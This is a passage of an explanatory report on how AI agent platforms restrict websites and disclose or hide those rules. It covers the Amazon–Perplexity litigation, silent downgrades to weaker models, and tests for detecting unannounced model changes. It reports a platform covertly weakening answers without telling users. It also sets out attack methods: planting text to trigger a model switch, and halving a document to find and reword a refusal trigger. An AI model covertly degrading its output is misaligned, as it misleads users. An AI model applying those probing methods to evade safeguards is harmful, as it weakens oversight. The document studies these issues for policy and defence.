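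The block seems more likely to be a mistake than a sign of hostility. The publisher allowed OpenAI's crawlers and had bought a 24-hour advertising campaign from OpenAI, partly as another way to reach OpenAI's support staff. The site check receives details of the chat along with the link, so some researchers suspect that users' earlier prompts can accidentally cause a block, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this.

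Whatever the cause, the block helped the publisher's competitors, because a user who asked ChatGPT for the day's news could still get it from those competitors' sites. The comparison tests would have produced the same results if OpenAI had wanted to favour them.

### Atlas and the publishers suing OpenAI

Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested Atlas in October 2025, soon after its release, and published the results in *Columbia Journalism Review* as *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025). A platform's legal interests seem a more likely explanation for what they found.

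When asked to summarise a PCMag article, Atlas drew on tweets about it, syndicated copies, citations in other outlets and related coverage instead of reading the article itself. PCMag's parent company, Ziff Davis, had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement that April.

The researchers then asked for a summary of an article from the New York Times, which was also suing OpenAI. This time the agent summarised reports on the same subject from the Guardian, the Washington Post, Reuters and the Associated Press. Three of the four had licensing agreements with OpenAI.

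The researchers wrote that Atlas "seems to avoid" media companies that are suing OpenAI. They didn't find the same pattern in Comet, Perplexity's browser. If the publishers themselves had been blocking AI browsers, Comet should have had similar trouble, because websites couldn't easily tell either browser from ordinary Chrome.

Another of their tests makes it less likely that Atlas was simply respecting publishers' blocks on crawlers. MIT Technology Review had blocked OpenAI's and Perplexity's crawlers, yet Atlas retrieved the full text of a 9,000-word subscriber-only article. The magazine's website loaded the text and then hid it from people with a pop-up, but the agent could still read it.

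The tests couldn't show why Atlas avoided the two publishers. OpenAI might have blocked their domains on legal advice, so that its agent wouldn't make further copies of articles during a copyright case. It might have been respecting the objections the publishers had raised by suing. Or the model might have learned the behaviour in training, without anyone writing a rule for these websites. Blocking the domains on legal advice would mainly serve OpenAI, while respecting the publishers' objections would serve the publishers too.

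The published article also doesn't give how many prompts the researchers tried, and it names only two of the companies suing OpenAI. In *OpenAI's Browser Avoids Large Part of the Web Like the Plague*, Tangermann treated the lawsuits as the established reason, which goes further than the Tow Center did. Researchers can no longer repeat the test because OpenAI has closed Atlas.

If legal disputes affect domain lists, the same website could be open to one company's agent and closed to another's. The New York Times, for example, sued OpenAI but licensed its work to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

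### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began with a cease-and-desist letter telling Perplexity to stop its agent, Comet, from shopping on Amazon's website (Thubron, *Amazon warns Perplexity with cease-and-desist over AI shopping agent*). Amazon said that Comet broke the site's terms of service, made shopping worse and put customers' privacy at risk.

Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The AI agent Comet worked inside customers' password-protected accounts, and Amazon said it couldn't distinguish Comet from a human shopper.

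Perplexity replied that its agent didn't have to identify itself. It accused Amazon of preferring human shoppers because adverts and product placements are more likely to influence them. Both companies had money at stake. Amazon sells advertising and has its own shopping agents, while Comet would be much less useful without the biggest online shop.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, according to The Decoder's *Amazon gets court order blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. She gave Perplexity a week to appeal, and the appeals court paused the order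 before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

That court, the Ninth Circuit, threw out the injunction on 4 August 2026. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges therefore had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers.

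Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains how Comet's design affected the answer. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The clearest account of this process is in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, a digital rights group, filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents news publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

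The judges decided that Comet's agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the agent's help. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the opinion and notes that the judges also worried that ordinary shoppers might be committing crimes if using an agent without a website's approval counted as hacking. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

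The judges also considered the public interest, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

The judges limited their decision to the meaning of "access" in these laws and to the facts before them, and added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The reasoning may not protect an agent such as Muse, because its requests to websites come from Meta's cloud and a court could more easily find that Meta is accessing the website.

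Amazon asked the judges to reconsider, arguing that website owners are entitled to guard against rogue agents and are in the best position to do so, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place on 10 September.

Amazon then filed an amended complaint, which relied more on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about what Perplexity's employees did might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December the judge had dismissed parts of the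 complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

### What a court-ordered site rule would require

The March injunction never took effect, but it shows what a court might demand. It would have barred Perplexity's agents from "accessing or providing access to" the protected areas of Amazon's store, according to Mealey's *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com* (2026). Perplexity would also have had to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet*.

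Blocking all of amazon.com would have been the quickest way to comply, but it would have gone further than the order by also stopping Comet from comparing prices on public product pages. A narrower rule is harder to write because a product page can have the same address whether or not the visitor has signed in, so a list of addresses can't separate the two cases. Perplexity would have needed to detect that the user was signed in, then stop the agent while letting the user keep browsing.

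A court might not accept even a few failures, so Perplexity would probably have to enforce the rule in code instead of relying on instructions to the model. The code would have to work on both phones and computers, and Perplexity would have to check after each update that it still did. If Amazon redesigned its sign-in page, for example, the detector might fail without anyone at Perplexity noticing.

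Destroying the data could be harder still. Users' conversations may mix screenshots of Amazon pages with information from other websites. A user might want to keep a conversation as a record of what the agent bought. The platform might want to keep some of the same screenshots to investigate misuse, so it would need to know exactly which data the court meant.

A website's demand has no such force by itself. A platform can refuse, as Perplexity did, or comply without a court examining the demand. A small platform facing a large company might find it cheaper to comply quietly, even if the law would have allowed its agent to continue.

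### Blocks by the websites themselves

Amazon also asked Meta to remove its store from Muse. Meta declined, so Amazon began blocking Muse on the night of 20 September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). Amazon told shoppers in pop-ups that an unauthorised AI agent was breaking its rules. If Meta had agreed, its users would still have been unable to use Muse to shop on Amazon, but Meta would have imposed the restriction, and no pop-up from Amazon would have shown them who wanted it.

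Amazon said it blocked Meta's Muse assistant over security, privacy and transparency concerns, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. According to Constantin, Amazon also alleged that Muse scraped account data and bypassed the personalised parts of Amazon's shopping pages. Before the block, Meta had said that Muse can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without being able to see them.

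Some of these concerns are about safety, but the complaint about personalisation is at least partly commercial. Amazon also says that shopping agents should get a business's agreement first, but it doesn't hold its own Buy for Me feature to that standard. The feature shops on other brands' websites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*, but a brand has to know about the feature to opt out.

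Banks have a stronger security argument. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said some agents transfer money by using login details that customers have shared and reading the screen. He called these methods "not secure", and the bank blocks them where it can, as Engadget reports. The Argentine news site Infobae reports that JPMorgan and the broker Charles Schwab confirmed they keep AI agents out of customers' accounts for security reasons.

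Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. This restriction is commercial, since paying Yelp doesn't make an agent safer. eBay's user agreement prohibits shopping agents that don't have eBay's permission.

Delta Air Lines' position is less clear. According to Infobae, Delta prevents agents from booking flights for users. But Engadget reports only that Delta has no integration that allows such bookings and wouldn't confirm whether it deliberately blocks particular agents. An agent might fail to book a Delta flight because of a deliberate ban or an ordinary bot test.

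Some website owners may block agents without deciding to. On 15 September 2026, Cloudflare, which protects and delivers many websites, changed its default settings for new domains to block AI agents on pages that display adverts, although owners can change this. Zillow, a property website, has acknowledged that its defences against scraping sometimes block agents it means to allow.

### How to tell the two kinds of block apart

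A website's owner can start with the logs, as the publisher did. An agent's visit can be hard to identify because it may look like an ordinary Chrome user's. The owner can ask the agent to open a page at a known time and then look for a request at that moment. Adding a random word to the address makes the visit easier to find, but an unfamiliar address could also trigger OpenAI's separate check for links that might leak private information, so it is best to try an ordinary public page first.

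Users don't have access to the logs, but they can make some useful comparisons:

| Check | Suggests a block by the website | Suggests a block by the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A pop-up or human test on the website | A notice from the agent about the platform's policy |
| Another company's agent | Also fails | Opens the site |
| Website's logs, if available | A rejected request | No request |

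No single check proves whether a website or an agent's platform blocked a visit. If a rival company's agent can open the site, the website may still have blocked the first agent, because websites can admit some companies' agents and block others. Yelp, for example, admits agents from companies that pay. If every agent fails, the website may have blocked none of them, because several platforms could have independently blocked the same dangerous site.

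An empty log also doesn't show whether a domain list or the model's own refusal stopped the agent, since the agent sends no request in either case. Rewording the task may help tell them apart, because a model might refuse one wording and accept another, while a domain list blocks the site whatever the wording. An administrator's rule can also stop the agent before it contacts the site, and an employee can check for this by repeating the test on a personal account.

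The publisher's case is convincing because the logs were empty, similar sites opened and the agent itself named a safety policy in its message. The Tow Center had less evidence of this kind, so it can't say whether a domain list, a written instruction or training kept Atlas away from the two publishers.

### Do platforms favour their partners?

Meta has signed agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy that let Muse shop on their sites, according to Infobae. These deals give Meta a reason to favour those shops. If Meta earned money from purchases at Walmart, for instance, it might want Muse to try Walmart before a cheaper shop.

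A platform could favor a partner's shop without blocking its competitors. It might give the agent detailed instructions for the partner's checkout and none for a competitor's, so that the agent completes more purchases at the partner's shop. It could also make the agent ask for permission more often on other sites. Users would probably notice only that the agent worked better at one shop.

So far, no public evidence shows that a platform has written site rules to favour its retail partners. The agreements are not evidence of this, because getting a shop's consent is also the simplest way for a platform to keep its agent from being blocked. Walmart's bot tests have continued to interrupt Muse even with the company's consent.

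The Tow Center found that three of Atlas's four substitute news sources had licensing deals with OpenAI. This is the closest evidence of a preference for licensed outlets, but four sources are too few to show one. If half of the suitable outlets had such deals, an agent choosing four at random would pick at least three licensed ones about 31% of the time. Reuters and the Associated Press are also obvious places to look for a report on the same story.

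The Decoder notes that Amazon has become a major investor in OpenAI, which might give OpenAI a reason to direct shoppers to Amazon. There is no evidence that it has, and the investment doesn't seem to have helped OpenAI's agents on Amazon's site. Infobae cites reports that Dots can't shop on Amazon either, and the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) says Amazon plans to block OpenAI's and Google's agents too.

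Even if Meta treats every shop equally, Muse's users may buy more from Meta's partners because some other shops block the agent. To look for deliberate favouring, researchers would need to compare partners with similar shops that also allow the agent. They could ask it many times for products that both shops sell at the same price, then record where it goes first, how often it asks for permission and whether it completes the purchase. This test could reveal a preference, but the researchers would still need internal documents to show who intended it.

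### Should agents answer to their users instead?

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) that an agent should represent its user and nobody else. They use the word "platform" for companies such as Amazon, Google and Meta, which stand between users and the people or businesses they want to reach. They expect AI companies such as OpenAI to seek the same position.

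Their argument begins with shopping platforms, which already take a share of each sale and may promote their own products or those of advertisers. Customers can still partly escape this influence by doing their own research or dealing directly with a seller. For instance, someone who enjoyed an Airbnb stay can arrange the next one with the owner. These opportunities become rarer when an agent does the research and the buying. The company that controls the agent could then favour businesses that buy adverts or share their revenue.

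Switching to another company would also get harder over time, because the current agent would have built up years of knowledge about its user. A new agent would start with none and give worse service.

Kapoor and colleagues also worry about control over what people do online. A social network can remove a post after someone publishes it, but an agent can refuse to write or send it, so the company can enforce its safety rules in advance, whether or not they are fair. The more tasks people give the agent, the more of their lives those rules affect.

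As an alternative, they propose an "agent advocate" that would act only in its user's interests and run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. Because few people would build their own, small companies could make them from open models. Governments would support this by funding models and computing power. Competition regulators could stop large platforms from shutting these agents out of their websites, much as net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking particular services.

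Such an agent would have no reason to avoid the New York Times because of OpenAI's legal problems, and a mistaken entry on OpenAI's domain list wouldn't affect it. But it would still encounter Amazon's pop-up, so the proposal includes rules for websites as well as better agents. Those rules would need exceptions. Otherwise, a bank might have to admit agents it considers unsafe.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles. Researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that an agent is loyal to its user. A company that makes agent advocates may later find it more profitable to serve advertisers. Many people may prefer a platform's agent because it is more convenient. Earlier attempts to decentralise online services have often failed.

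The most serious objection is that protecting many users at once requires some central control. A platform can use the first attacks on its users to protect the rest, but if every agent worked alone, each user might discover the same attack separately. A platform can also suspend someone who uses its agent to steal, while an agent advocate loyal only to its user would keep helping the thief. Kapoor and colleagues accept part of this objection, writing that central control makes it easier to govern users and that a decentralised system would be freer but riskier.

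Kapoor and colleagues propose shared institutions to reduce the risk. Each agent would carry credentials describing what it can do and linking it to a person or company that can answer for its actions. Independent clearinghouses, similar to the systems that process card payments, would handle transactions between agents and check for fraud and prompt injection. Other agents could detect and stop malicious ones. They don't think clearinghouses would become new platforms, because each would do only one job.

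These ideas would help most when one agent deals with another. They would help less when an agent reads a hostile email and then deletes its user's files, because no transaction would pass through a clearinghouse. Someone would still have to collect reports of such attacks and distribute the fixes.

Someone other than the company that controls the agent could decide which websites to restrict. A security organisation, for example, could offer a list of dangerous websites that anyone's agent could use, much like the lists for ad blockers, and users could override entries they disagreed with. The organisation would need reports from users to keep the list current, so people who wanted complete privacy would contribute less to everyone's protection.

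However, a voluntary list can't stop a user who intends harm, because a spammer would turn it off. Someone running an open-weight agent at home could likewise ignore a court order until a court dealt with them personally. Central control is therefore easiest to justify for rules that protect other people from the user, and hardest for rules that serve the platform, which the platform couldn't impose without that control.

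When a rule is meant only to protect the user, a platform can let the user override the rule and still keep its monitors. Anthropic did this for financial websites when it replaced its block on them with a request for the user's permission.

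## What are users and website owners told?

Users can't override a rule, and website owners can't object to it, unless they know it exists. Platforms usually tell the public that their agents avoid some websites, and often which categories they avoid. They publish much less about individual sites, and very little about when rules changed.

### How much each platform discloses

The Google column below describes Google's agent in Chrome as the company presented it in 2025, except for the last row, which covers its Gemini assistant. The final column covers Firefox, which isn't an agent platform, but whose maker, Mozilla, also changes how the browser behaves on particular websites.

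| Information | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That restrictions or site rules exist | Yes, most clearly on the page for a discontinued agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Categories | Broad reasons only: safety, security and compliance | Blocks adult and piracy sites, asks before financial ones | Asks before sensitive sites, such as banking and medical ones | Fixes for websites that don't work properly |
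| Which sites | No list of blocked sites | No list of blocked sites | No list in its description | Every site with a fix |
| Why this site | Sometimes a message that names a safety policy | Only the general categories | Not described | A link to a public bug report |
| When a rule changed | No public record of blocks | Release notes for some improvements | Not described | Dates in the bug report |
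| How to object | Contact support | An address for sites the list has missed | One owner used a public forum | Switch off the fix or comment on the report |

Anthropic is the most specific of the three agent platforms about what it blocks. It admits its list is probably incomplete and asks people to report adult or piracy sites it has missed. It gives no similar address for reporting sites blocked by mistake.

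Anthropic also announced in its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* that, as of September 2025, the agent could navigate Slack, Google Calendar, Gmail, Google Docs and GitHub with less help from the user. Users can therefore know that the agent behaves differently on these five sites, but not what instructions it has for them. No entry in the notes up to December 2025 mentions a change to the blocked categories.

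Administrators can be just as poorly informed. OpenAI's guide for them explains in detail the site rules they can set but leaves out OpenAI's own domain list. An administrator who allows a site and still can't open it could spend hours looking for a mistake in their own company's settings.

### OpenAI's help pages on its cloud browser

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* told users that a page might not open because the website was blocking automated visitors or because the site was "unavailable for safety, security, or compliance reasons". The second explanation was vague, but it suggested that OpenAI might be responsible.

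By late November, OpenAI had removed it. The page, last updated in October, now tells users whose task has been blocked: "These restrictions are set by the website, not by ChatGPT." Another answer near the end says that ChatGPT "may restrict an action", but not that it may refuse to open a site.

The new sentence is accurate if it refers only to websites' own security measures, which are described just before it. But someone whose agent has just refused to open a page will probably take it as a general explanation for such refusals, and not all of them come from the website. According to Codex's error message, a policy on OpenAI's side blocked the publisher's site.

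OpenAI hasn't explained the edit. Between the two versions, the browser became able to sign in to websites and OpenAI rewrote most of the page, so OpenAI may have dropped the older sentence by accident. A clearer statement was still online in September, but it was on the page for the discontinued ChatGPT agent, where few people with a question about the current product would look. The statement described a blocklist that covered both the agent's browser and its connectors, which link it to apps such as Gmail.

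The wording affects what people try next. The current page suggests that users open the site themselves or go to a different one, and it refers website owners to OpenAI's guide for letting the browser through a firewall. That guide covers only blocks on the website's side, so an owner could follow every step and see no improvement.

### What users see when an agent stops

The same block can produce different messages in different products. When Search Engine Journal's writer tried the publisher's site, Codex named the site-safety policy, but ChatGPT gave only a general error. The article also lists several other wordings people have reported. One, "URL cannot be opened (non-retryable error)", sounds like a technical fault, so a user who saw it would have no reason to suspect a policy.

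A more specific message helps only if it is correct. In *Codex Browser blocked on Personal Pro*, the error message attributed the block to a policy set by an administrator, although the account had none.

Settings can mislead people too. In *Codex with ‘unrestricted internet access’ are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist*, an October 2025 post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that Codex could reach only common sources of software, such as GitHub. Requests to other domains failed with error 403 (access forbidden) before reaching the server. The developer asked OpenAI to be open about the limit or let people apply for more domains.

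According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the unrestricted option allows all domains. If the developer's tests were sound, the label was wrong. However, users select the documented option for each environment, while the developer had set an environment variable, a value that programs read from the system they run on. That variable may not have controlled Codex's access at all. No reply from OpenAI in the thread settles the question.

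The same documentation includes the full list for a narrower preset of about 70 domains that programmers often need. OpenAI publishes this list even though an attacker could use it to work out where a hijacked agent can send data.

### Requests that went to a weaker model

Sometimes an agent keeps working with no sign that anything has changed. In February 2026, OpenAI was sending some requests for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors looked for suspicious cybersecurity work and moved it to the less capable model.

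One user described the effect in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Codex had worked normally all morning, then became much slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 had completed the response. They later wrote that it had happened again, even after they verified their identity with OpenAI, which should have restored their access.

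OpenAI had begun adding notices, first in a test version of Codex's command-line program, and planned to add them to other versions within days. It acknowledged that its monitors could flag legitimate work and gave users a command for reporting mistakes. It also planned to judge most requests individually instead of restricting whole accounts, because an account-wide restriction could also move a user's unrelated work to the weaker model.

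In this case the notices arrived late, but Anthropic deliberately designed a restriction with no notice to users. At its release on 9 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 gave weakened answers to some requests about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. The restriction was "not visible to the user", according to a paragraph in Anthropic's 319-page safety report. Anthropic estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

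Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic could keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Telling users about the restriction addresses the secrecy but not Howard's complaint.

Anthropic apologised and changed the policy the day after the release. Users would now see when a flagged request was moved to Opus 4.8, and developers' software would receive a reason for any refusal. The restriction remained. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic justified it partly by its ban on using Claude to build competing models and partly by national security.

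Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the current system, in which users get a notice each time the model switches and a label shows which model wrote the answer. The help page lists the subjects that can cause a switch, including offensive cybersecurity and much of biology. Users can turn off automatic switching, so that the conversation pauses instead and they decide what to do. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says users will get similar notices for its Opus 5 models.

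These checks cover everything the model reads, including web search results and files, so an agent could switch models because of a sentence about toxins on a page the user has never seen. An attacker might put such text on a website on purpose to trigger a switch to a model that is easier to fool. The attacker would probably gain little, because Anthropic reports that fewer than 0.08% of attacks in its internal tests succeed against Opus 4.8 with the current safeguards.

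### Notices for other software

Many agents run inside another company's product, where a message written for a person might go unseen. The developer's software calls the model through an API, an interface for programs. When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's API returns a refusal with a category that identifies the classifier. The software can then try another model or explain the refusal to its user.

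Other agents may need to know about a restriction too. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, propose a common format for agents to report their status to a server that other software can monitor. An agent's operators or a safety program could mark it as "quarantined" or "under-review". That mark would override the agent's own report, because an agent compromised by a prompt injection might still report that it is working normally. For example, a company's payments agent could stop accepting invoices from a quarantined purchasing agent.

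The server would record who set each state and when, but not what the agents wrote. This record would give a company evidence of when someone intervened, but wouldn't create another copy of its private data. The proposal is at version 0.1, and no standards body has endorsed it. It covers only the states of agents, so a newspaper couldn't use it to find out that an agent refuses to open the newspaper's website.

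### How outsiders detect an unannounced change

Users often notice that an agent is behaving differently, but they can be wrong about what changed. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, OpenAI's report on complaints about its coding agent, found that response times had improved overall, although users thought the agent had slowed down. In a few of the sessions examined, the agent was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. Investigating the complaints also uncovered a subtle bug that gave the model unusual sequences of text to continue.

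Users also can't tell from the model's name whether an agent has changed. Anthropic promises that each model ID in its API refers to one fixed version. But a Japanese developer's analysis, *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, points out that users can experience a decline when only the software around the model has changed, as happened with Claude Code in spring 2026.

A better approach is to give the agent the same task many times and count what it does. Suppose a tester builds a simple booking page and never changes it. In March the agent asks for permission in 2 of 50 attempts, and in April in 12 of 50. If the agent's behavior had not changed, a difference at least this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

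Repeating a test also keeps testers from mistaking an intermittent fault for a permanent rule, or from missing the fault entirely. In *ChatGPT App MCP tool calls blocked by OpenAI safety checks*, a developer describes requests that OpenAI's checks stopped before they reached the developer's server. The developer varied the file names and found that capital letters and underscores alone didn't cause the problem. Equivalent requests sometimes passed after a harmless one had succeeded, then failed again later.

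A website's owner can test whether a change applies to only one site by putting identical pages on two domains and giving the agent the same task on both. If the agent becomes more cautious on both pages, the platform has probably changed the model or its general instructions. If it does so on only one, a rule for that site is more likely.

Server logs can then show whether the agent tried to visit. OpenAI's cloud browser is easier to identify in the logs than an agent that looks like an ordinary Chrome user, because it adds a cryptographic signature to each request, which owners can check against OpenAI's public keys. If they find no such requests, they can be more confident that the agent didn't try to visit.

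### Statistical tests of the model

Researchers have also developed tests for whether the model behind an API has changed. *You've Changed* (2025) compares features of the text in two sets of answers, one earlier and one later. For each feature, it uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two distributions:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Here F₁(x) is the share of earlier answers that score x or less on the feature, and F₂(x) is the same share for later answers. Suppose the feature is average sentence length. If 50% of the earlier answers average 15 words or fewer per sentence, but 80% of the later ones do, D is at least 0.3. With 100 answers in each set, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons. In practice, though, the platform may change the model while the tester is still collecting the second set.

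*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports error rates for a similar method. The test takes about ten answers to each of a set of prompts and measures how closely they resemble answers from a reference model. When allowed to report a change wrongly 5% of the time, it detected altered models 77.4% of the time in the median case.

Those rates are good enough for investigating a particular suspicion but awkward for constant monitoring. Running the test every day on an unchanged model would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Requiring alarms on two days in a row would reduce that to about one, if the tests were independent, but the chance of catching a real change on any given pair of days would fall to 60%.

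*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows how common unannounced changes may be. The researchers checked 189 API endpoints, each offering one model from one provider, every hour for more than four months. Each time, they requested a single token, a small unit of text, and the probabilities the model had assigned to possible tokens. These probabilities can reveal a change even when the visible answer stays the same.

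At this scale, a 5% false alarm rate would have produced about 27,000 false alarms. The researchers therefore reported a change only when the shift was large both in absolute terms and compared with the endpoint's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, about 15% of those they monitored. Thirty-four of these changes affected open-weight models, where users might expect more stability because the weights are public. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation from providers, nobody can tell how many of the 37 suspected changes were real.

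An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, model compression and new instructions among the possible changes, and a user may care about some of these far more than others.

A dishonest provider could try to recognise test requests and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic. But this method needs a copy of the genuine model for comparison, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or ChatGPT.

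Browser agents are harder to test than APIs because each task has many steps, websites change, and the products don't normally show users the model's probabilities. Safeguards can also affect the results. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because some test prompts were refused or sent to Opus 4.8. When the switch is visible, evaluators can at least separate the two models' answers. With the hidden restriction, they might have mistaken deliberately weakened answers for the best Fable 5 could do.

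### Does a published rule help attackers?

Anthropic defended secrecy in the same statement in which it withdrew its hidden restriction. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the statement at length. "Visible safeguards can be probed", Anthropic wrote, so they have to be robust, which takes time. It said hidden safeguards can be narrower, which let it release the model sooner with very few false positives.

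Visible refusals can help attackers work out what triggers them. Suppose one sentence in a 1,000-sentence document triggers a refusal. An attacker can submit half of the document, see whether the refusal remains, and keep halving. After about ten attempts, they will have found the sentence and can reword it. If the model quietly gave worse answers instead, the attacker would have to judge the quality of each one. But honest users would have the same difficulty, and might rely on a bad answer without knowing that the platform had weakened it.

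Openness about safeguards can also inconvenience honest users, because a visible safeguard may have to be broader to withstand probing and would then block more harmless requests. Anthropic warned of more false positives as it adjusted its classifiers.

Platforms can slow down attempts to probe a rule without hiding the rule itself. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic now charges for some refused requests. It charges only in the categories where it says false positives are rarest, though a researcher whose request the classifier wrongly flags still pays. Platforms can also suspend accounts that submit hundreds of variations of the same request.

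Secrecy is much less useful for a domain list, because attackers can find out whether their own site is blocked by asking an agent to open it. There is still some reason not to publish the full list, since it would give people a directory of pirate and malware sites and show criminals which sites the platform had missed. But an honest owner who doesn't use agents is the least likely to discover a block, having no reason to test for one.

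Platforms could disclose more without publishing everything. A reason category, such as "malware", "adult content" or "legal", would help a website owner understand a block while revealing little about how the platform detected the problem. Telling the owner directly would be most useful when criminals have hacked a legitimate site, because the owner may be the only person who can repair it. A notice might prompt a criminal owner to move to a new domain sooner, but they could discover the block through their own tests anyway.

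When publicity could interfere with a fix, the platform can publish later. OpenAI did this with Atlas, describing an attack in detail only after releasing a model trained to resist it. A dated record of past site rules, even one published months late, would let researchers check whether a platform had treated its partners or opponents differently. Platforms have the least reason to keep rules secret when they adopt them because of a lawsuit or a business deal, since no attacker would benefit from knowing them.

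### Firefox's public list of fixes

Mozilla already publishes the changes Firefox makes for specific websites. Some websites work badly in Firefox, for example because their developers tested them only in Chrome. Firefox includes small fixes for these sites. A fix may change part of a page's code or make Firefox identify itself as a different browser. Anyone can see the fixes, listed by website, by typing "about:compat" into the Firefox address bar. Each entry links to a public bug report and has a button to switch the fix off.

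The button also helps users find faults. If a shop's checkout stops working, the user can disable the fix and reload the page to see whether the fix was the cause. An agent platform could offer a similar button for site-specific instructions. A user whose agent keeps choosing the wrong flight could then turn off the instructions and run the task again.

Firefox's fixes are a better precedent for navigation instructions than for security instructions. An attacker would gain little by targeting a fix for a broken menu, but might use instructions for recognising malicious emails to write one that is harder to detect. Platforms could publish the navigation instructions and describe the security ones only in general terms. Letting users turn off security instructions would also be risky, because an attacker could try to persuade them to do it.

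### Where a website's owner can appeal

Users have some ways to challenge a platform's decision. If OpenAI acts against a user's content or activity, the user can appeal by email or through support, and OpenAI "may notify" them of its reasons (*Transparency & content moderation*, 2026). If a user's legitimate work in biology or cybersecurity is repeatedly blocked, OpenAI asks them to send support the exact message, the time, the model and, if possible, the request's ID (*Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*).

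Neither process suits the owner of a website that an agent won't open. The owner may not have an account, and hasn't done anything on OpenAI's service that OpenAI could act against. They also won't have the error message or the request ID unless they run the agent themselves or a user sends them. The blocked publisher reached OpenAI's specialist teams only with the help of an adviser who could gather technical evidence.

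Mayr made a similar complaint about Google's Gemini in *False Positive Domain Block on Google Gemini Live Browsing (sourceoftrust.com)*, a post on Google's developer forum. According to Mayr, the assistant refused to analyse Mayr's business website because of oversensitive safety filters. But the symptoms Mayr described could also come from the model itself declining the request.

Google has long had a better process for a similar problem. Its Safe Browsing service keeps a list of dangerous websites, which Chrome, Firefox and Safari use to warn people before they open one. Anyone can look up a site's status on a public page. Owners who prove they control a site can see what kind of problem Google found, often with examples of the affected pages. After fixing it, they can describe what they did and request a review. Reviews usually take about a day for phishing and a few days for malware,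 but can take several weeks for a site that hackers have filled with spam.

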